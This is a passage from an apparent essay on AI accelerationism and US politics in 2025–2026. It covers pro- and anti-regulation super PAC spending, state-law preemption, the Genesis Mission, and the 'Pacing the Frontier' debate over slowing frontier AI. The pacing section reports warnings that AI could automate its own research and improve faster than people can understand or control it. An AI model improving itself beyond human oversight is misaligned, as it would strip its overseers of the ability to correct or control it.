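In December 2023, two months after the manifesto, Andreessen's business partner Ben Horowitz wrote that their firm would support any candidate who wanted "an optimistic technology-enabled future" and oppose any who would choke off important technologies. He described the firm as a nonpartisan, single-issue voter. The two men endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024, citing his positions on cryptocurrency and AI and their fear of a tax on unrealized investment gains. That October, Horowitz told his staff that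 he would also donate to help Kamala Harris, a friend. The pace of AI was therefore not the only reason for their choices in 2024.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is the largest attempt to elect politicians who would speed up AI. It is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money on elections but can't give it to candidates. It launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News that it supports "pro-innovation candidates" who see the need for a national framework. It has one arm for each party.

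Andreessen and Horowitz had each given $12.5 million by January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), and eventually gave $25 million each. NOTUS (2026) lists OpenAI president Greg Brockman and investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway among the other main donors.

A rival network called Public First, with significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. By late June, groups that favored safety rules had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million by groups that favored faster innovation, according to Fortune (2026).

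The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in a Democratic primary for Congress, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Under the speed test, the value of defeating Bores depends on how differently he and Lasher would affect AI, so Leading the Future's spending may have done very little to speed it up.

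The PACs did worse in the November general election. The most Leading the Future spent on a close race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) looked at twelve competitive races in which the cryptocurrency and AI industries had spent money. The side they backed lost nine of them, and the industries spent $74.7 million on losers, compared with $28.3 million on winners. The PACs' candidates did win in safe seats, but White explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that they would have won anyway.

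These results are weak evidence about what voters think of accelerationism. Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, because 2026 was a bad year for Republicans. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI super PACs in Texas were running ads that didn't mention AI, so those ads gave voters no chance to judge a candidate on the issue.

Voters judged data centers more directly, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centers also shaped several key races. People can vote against a noisy data center near their home and still want AI to cure cancer, but faster AI development requires data centers.

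An accelerationist could fairly answer that an unpopular policy may still save lives, but it won't speed anything up if it loses elections. *Failing the Future* had made this point months earlier. In it, Leicht called maximalist accelerationism "more luxury belief than policy platform" and warned that politics would stop AI progress unless its supporters acknowledged and managed the risks.

### One rulebook or fifty

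In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a national law that would override them.

The best argument for an override is that a company with users in every state may have to satisfy fifty sets of rules, and a startup with ten employees can't afford the lawyers to do that. This is a strong argument against fifty different definitions of a biased hiring tool. It is much weaker against the RAISE Act, which applies only to the largest developers and requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A company that can spend billions of dollars on a model can meet those requirements without delaying its next model by much.

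The test also favors removing state rules whether or not a national rule replaces them. If Congress overrode the RAISE Act without replacing it, AI would probably advance at least as fast as it would under a single set of national rules, so someone who cared only about speed would have no reason to ask for national rules.

An override is also an odd cause for a movement whose founders want high variety and little central control, since letting fifty states try different rules creates variety. An accelerationist can reply that California's rules in effect bind the whole country because so many AI companies are based there. That complaint about California is fair, but it doesn't justify stopping Vermont from protecting its own residents.

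### A government program for discovery

The Genesis Mission fits the humanitarian version of the test better than any of these fights, because its purpose is scientific discovery. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy is to combine its laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, train AI models on that data, and connect the models to automated laboratories that can run experiments. The department aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

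Doubling in ten years means growing by about 7 percent a year. By the measure Bloom and his co-authors used, American research productivity has fallen by about 5 percent a year since the 1930s, so the program would have to reverse a long decline. The order requires annual reports on what the program achieves, which should help outsiders check its progress.

Even critics of the AI race can appreciate that the program gives scientists better data and doesn't depend on removing safety rules. Javorsky thinks medicine needs better data more than it needs bigger general models. However, earlier that year the same administration had asked Congress to cut the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, by about 40 percent, but Congress refused.

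In the equation for ideas, a 40 percent cut in research effort slows discovery by about 23 percent if λ is 0.5 and by 40 percent if λ is 1. To offset the cut, AI would have to make the remaining researchers about 29 percent more productive in the first case and 67 percent more productive in the second. An accelerationist who praised the Genesis Mission but ignored the proposed cut would be leaving out part of the government's effect on discovery.

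### The dispute over pacing

In 2026 employees of the AI companies began to call for slowing down. In July, 1,171 of them, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI may soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people can understand or control it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI improves, without stopping it. They did not ask the government to slow anything down yet.

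On the blog Noahpinion, writers from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, identified three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. Someone can accept the first two and reject the third, for example because they fear how a government would use the option.

In September, Amodei argued that safety work could no longer keep up and that companies should improve their models more slowly. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within a day or so and promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Amodei still opposes a general pause, but in November he proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block dangerous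 training. The laws would also impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, rejected the whole approach. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to and to ask for nothing in return (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). Instead of government approvals, he would rely on product liability, which lets people harmed by a product sue its maker. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios ("AI leaders beg", December 2026).

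Sacks had a point about permission, because Anthropic later postponed training its next model though no law required it to. But companies want a common rule because, as the employees' letter explains, each is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Liability also suits some dangers much better than others. The threat of lawsuits gives a company a reason to test an acne app carefully. Nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit after human extinction, so the threat gives much less protection against it.

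The charge of regulatory capture is partly right. A large company can afford inspectors and risk reports more easily than a startup can, and a government with the power to block training could use that power to protect the current leaders. But the proposed wait would apply first to whoever had the strongest model, which could let the closest rivals catch up.

Verdon fears that the government could take over the leading laboratories. This fear applies to Amodei's plan too, because even a modest pacing law would bring officials a little closer to being able to do this.

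Other critics thought the plan far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. He thinks Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait amounts to slowing to 85, when the driver should stop the car. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, points out that the companies kept releasing stronger models after agreeing to pace the frontier.

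Part of the dispute is over words. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains of "pacing" that "no one knows what that means", so opponents accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argues that the letter's opponents imagine progress that is extremely fast by historical standards but slow compared with what self-improving AI might achieve. Most signatories would happily accept that speed, but they want to prevent a runaway process that the opponents don't expect.

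### When faster AI isn't faster discovery

People who use the speed test usually treat faster AI and faster discovery as the same thing, but a policy can help one and not the other. The table compares five policies.

| Policy | Effect on AI | Effect on discovery | Accelerationists' record |
|---|---|---|---|
| More public money for research | Small | Faster | Mixed |
| More visas for scientists and engineers | Faster | Faster | Divided |
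| Quicker clinical trials | Almost none | Cures arrive much sooner | Support, but little campaigning |
| Selling advanced chips to China | Faster there, perhaps slower in America | Depends on who uses them, and for what | Divided |
| Quicker permits for data centers | Faster | Faster if researchers get to use them | Strong support |

Clinical trials are the clearest case, since testing drugs twice as fast could save patients almost as much time as discovering them ten times faster. If Leading the Future's donors cared mainly about patients, one might expect them to give some money to candidates who would speed up trials. Both of the network's stated aims are about AI regulation, but it describes itself as an AI group, and its donors may support medical reform in other ways.

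Andreessen's record on research budgets is hard to reconcile with the goal of faster discovery. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that he wrote in a private group chat that the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, should get "the bureaucratic death penalty". He may believe that something better would replace it, and some scientists also find the agency slow and timid. But an accelerationist who thinks a two-year delay to an AI model is deadly should worry just as much about the years it would take to replace a major funder of science.

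Skilled immigration should be easy, because it speeds up AI and other research. In 2023 the National Foundation for American Policy found that 28 of 43 leading American AI companies had immigrant founders. In late 2024 Elon Musk loudly defended visas for skilled workers when other Trump supporters attacked them. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new visas of this kind. By the speed test the fee was a serious mistake, and a voter who cares only about speed should have treated it as seriously as a law that delayed an AI model.

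Chip exports raise the question of whose progress counts. If a cure found in Shanghai also saves Americans, someone who wants discoveries as soon as possible should be glad to see Chinese scientists get better chips. But many accelerationists also want America to win, so they have to weigh speed against national power. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that safety advocates, including Anthropic, have supported limits on chip exports. Someone judging by speed would count these limits against them, although some accelerationists support the same limits.

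*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, deliberately separates the speed of making AI more capable from the speed of putting it to use. They propose that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power and shift some of it from capabilities research to serving customers and safety research. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of computing power, while serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI's abilities by about a year.

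In the short run, scientists could get more from AI this way. Suppose that models normally become twice as useful each year for the same amount of computing power, and that the change cuts this to 1.4 times. Customers start with 2.7 times as much computing power, so they are better off for almost three years. After that, they would have been better off with the faster rate of improvement.

An accelerationist can reasonably answer that running more copies of a weaker model won't solve some problems. A thousand copies of a 2024 model would probably not have proved the Riemann hypothesis. But for many tasks in medicine, such as reading scans or finding patients for a trial, today's models may be good enough, and using them more widely could help more than developing a more capable model.

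### When slowing down is faster

A consistent accelerationist should sometimes vote for a slower policy. The writer Venkatesh Rao made this case in his newsletter piece *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026), published on September 13, the day after Amodei's first pacing essay appeared. He sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a saying popular in military training. Rao also criticizes the movement's usual opponents. Four days later, in *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026), he attacked effective altruists for their growing power over AI, and for being good at quantifying their uncertainty but bad at doubting the models that produce those numbers.

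An accident can cause a much longer delay than the precautions that would have prevented it. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Regulators stopped the university's trials, and investors and scientists became far more cautious about the whole field. The United States did not approve its first gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. Technical problems and later accidents account for some of the wait, but a more careful trial might well have brought the treatments sooner.

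Suppose that AI at full speed makes 10 units of progress a year but has a 10 percent chance each year of an accident that leads to a five-year ban. On average, a ban follows every ten years of work, so AI makes 100 units in 15 years, or 6.7 a year. At a more careful pace, AI makes only 8 units a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of such an accident. It then averages 800 units in 105 years, or 7.6 a year. The slower pace produces more progress over the long run, even if we ignore the harm to the accident's victims.

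The result depends on how the public reacts, since full speed would produce more progress if the ban lasted less than about 2.9 years. It also depends on whether precautions prevent accidents, which Barnett doubts. Still, anyone who judges laws by speed has to make estimates like these, and can't reject a safety law simply because it delays the next model.

### What speed leaves out

Two policies could bring the same cure in the same year, but under one every hospital can afford the treatment, while under the other it costs $500,000 and most patients die without it. If the third step of the test measures only when discoveries arrive, the two policies score equally.

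Accelerationists respond to worries about inequality by arguing that growth has done more for poor people than almost anything else. Extreme poverty fell from more than a third of the world's people in 1990 to about a tenth by the early 2020s, largely because of growth in Asia. Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value their technologies create and the rest goes to everyone else. Even very expensive drugs usually become cheap after their patents expire.

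But Nordhaus studied the American economy from 1948 to 2001, when most people earned a living by working. If AI did most of that work, cheaper goods might not make up for lost wages. A voter who wants growth to reach the poor therefore needs to know what a candidate would do about taxes, jobs and the price of medicine, but applying the speed test means ignoring those policies.

The test also leaves out consent and rights. A law that let companies train AI on everyone's medical records without permission would probably speed up medical research. So would a law that forced prisoners into early drug trials, but almost everyone would reject it. But asking for consent doesn't have to be slow. Half a million people volunteered for the UK Biobank, and during the Covid pandemic some healthy people volunteered to be infected with the virus so that researchers could study it. A government can look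 for ways to make volunteering easier before it considers laws that bypass consent.

Concentrated power is the hardest omission to assess, because both sides fear it. Accelerationists point out that regulation often helps big companies. After Europe's privacy law took effect in 2018, Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers, and that the market for those suppliers became 17 percent more concentrated, with Google gaining ground on smaller rivals. AI rules could easily favor big companies in the same way.

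A rule can avoid some of this by exempting small companies, as the RAISE Act does. Leaving AI unregulated wouldn't spread power evenly either, since only a few companies can afford to train the strongest models. The first of them to automate its own research might pull far ahead of everyone else. Someone worried about power should therefore ask who would gain it under each law, which is a separate question from how fast AI would advance.

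### Who profits from speed

Critics often dismiss accelerationism as an ethic made for investors, but its promoters' financial motives don't show that their argument is wrong. The loudest promoters do stand to gain, and Andreessen and Horowitz's $50 million to Leading the Future could be a good investment if it held off rules that would cost their companies more. Still, if a cancer drug works, patients who wait for it lose something, even if the person who points this out owns shares in its maker.

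The charge also applies to people who want to slow down. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and observes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the calls for pacing may be sincere but thinks a slowdown would also be strategically useful to the leading laboratories. Anthropic's share price rose by about 8 percent when it announced its waiting period and training delay, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One day's trading proves little, but investors evidently didn't think that caution would ruin the company.

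Some of the suspicion is unfair. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) says he signed the employees' letter simply because he agreed with it, and he believes everyone he knows who signed was sincere too. He suspects that some people look for hidden motives because it would be disturbing if the signatories meant what they wrote. Accelerationists should be presumed sincere too. Many have no money in AI, and many have watched someone die of a disease that a later treatment could have cured.

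Motives matter more when an argument relies on a forecast that nobody else can check. Anyone can check the arithmetic of a delay, but people have to decide how far to trust someone who predicts that the next AI model will find a cure. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that AI will cure most cancers within ten years. If an investor would predict this 90 percent of the time if it were true and 80 percent of the time if it were false, the investor's prediction should raise your estimate only to 53 percent. If an independent scientist would predict it 90 percent of the time if it were true but only 30 percent of the time if it were false, the scientist's prediction should raise your estimate to 75 percent.

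Secrecy makes this kind of judgment harder, because voters can't take into account an interest they don't know about. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes an Intercept analysis that found Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

Forecasters with money at stake can earn more trust by making predictions that could be proved wrong. Amodei has done this to some extent by predicting cures for most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Andreessen's claim that AI is a "universal problem solver" includes no date or specific disease, so no result before the next election could count against it.
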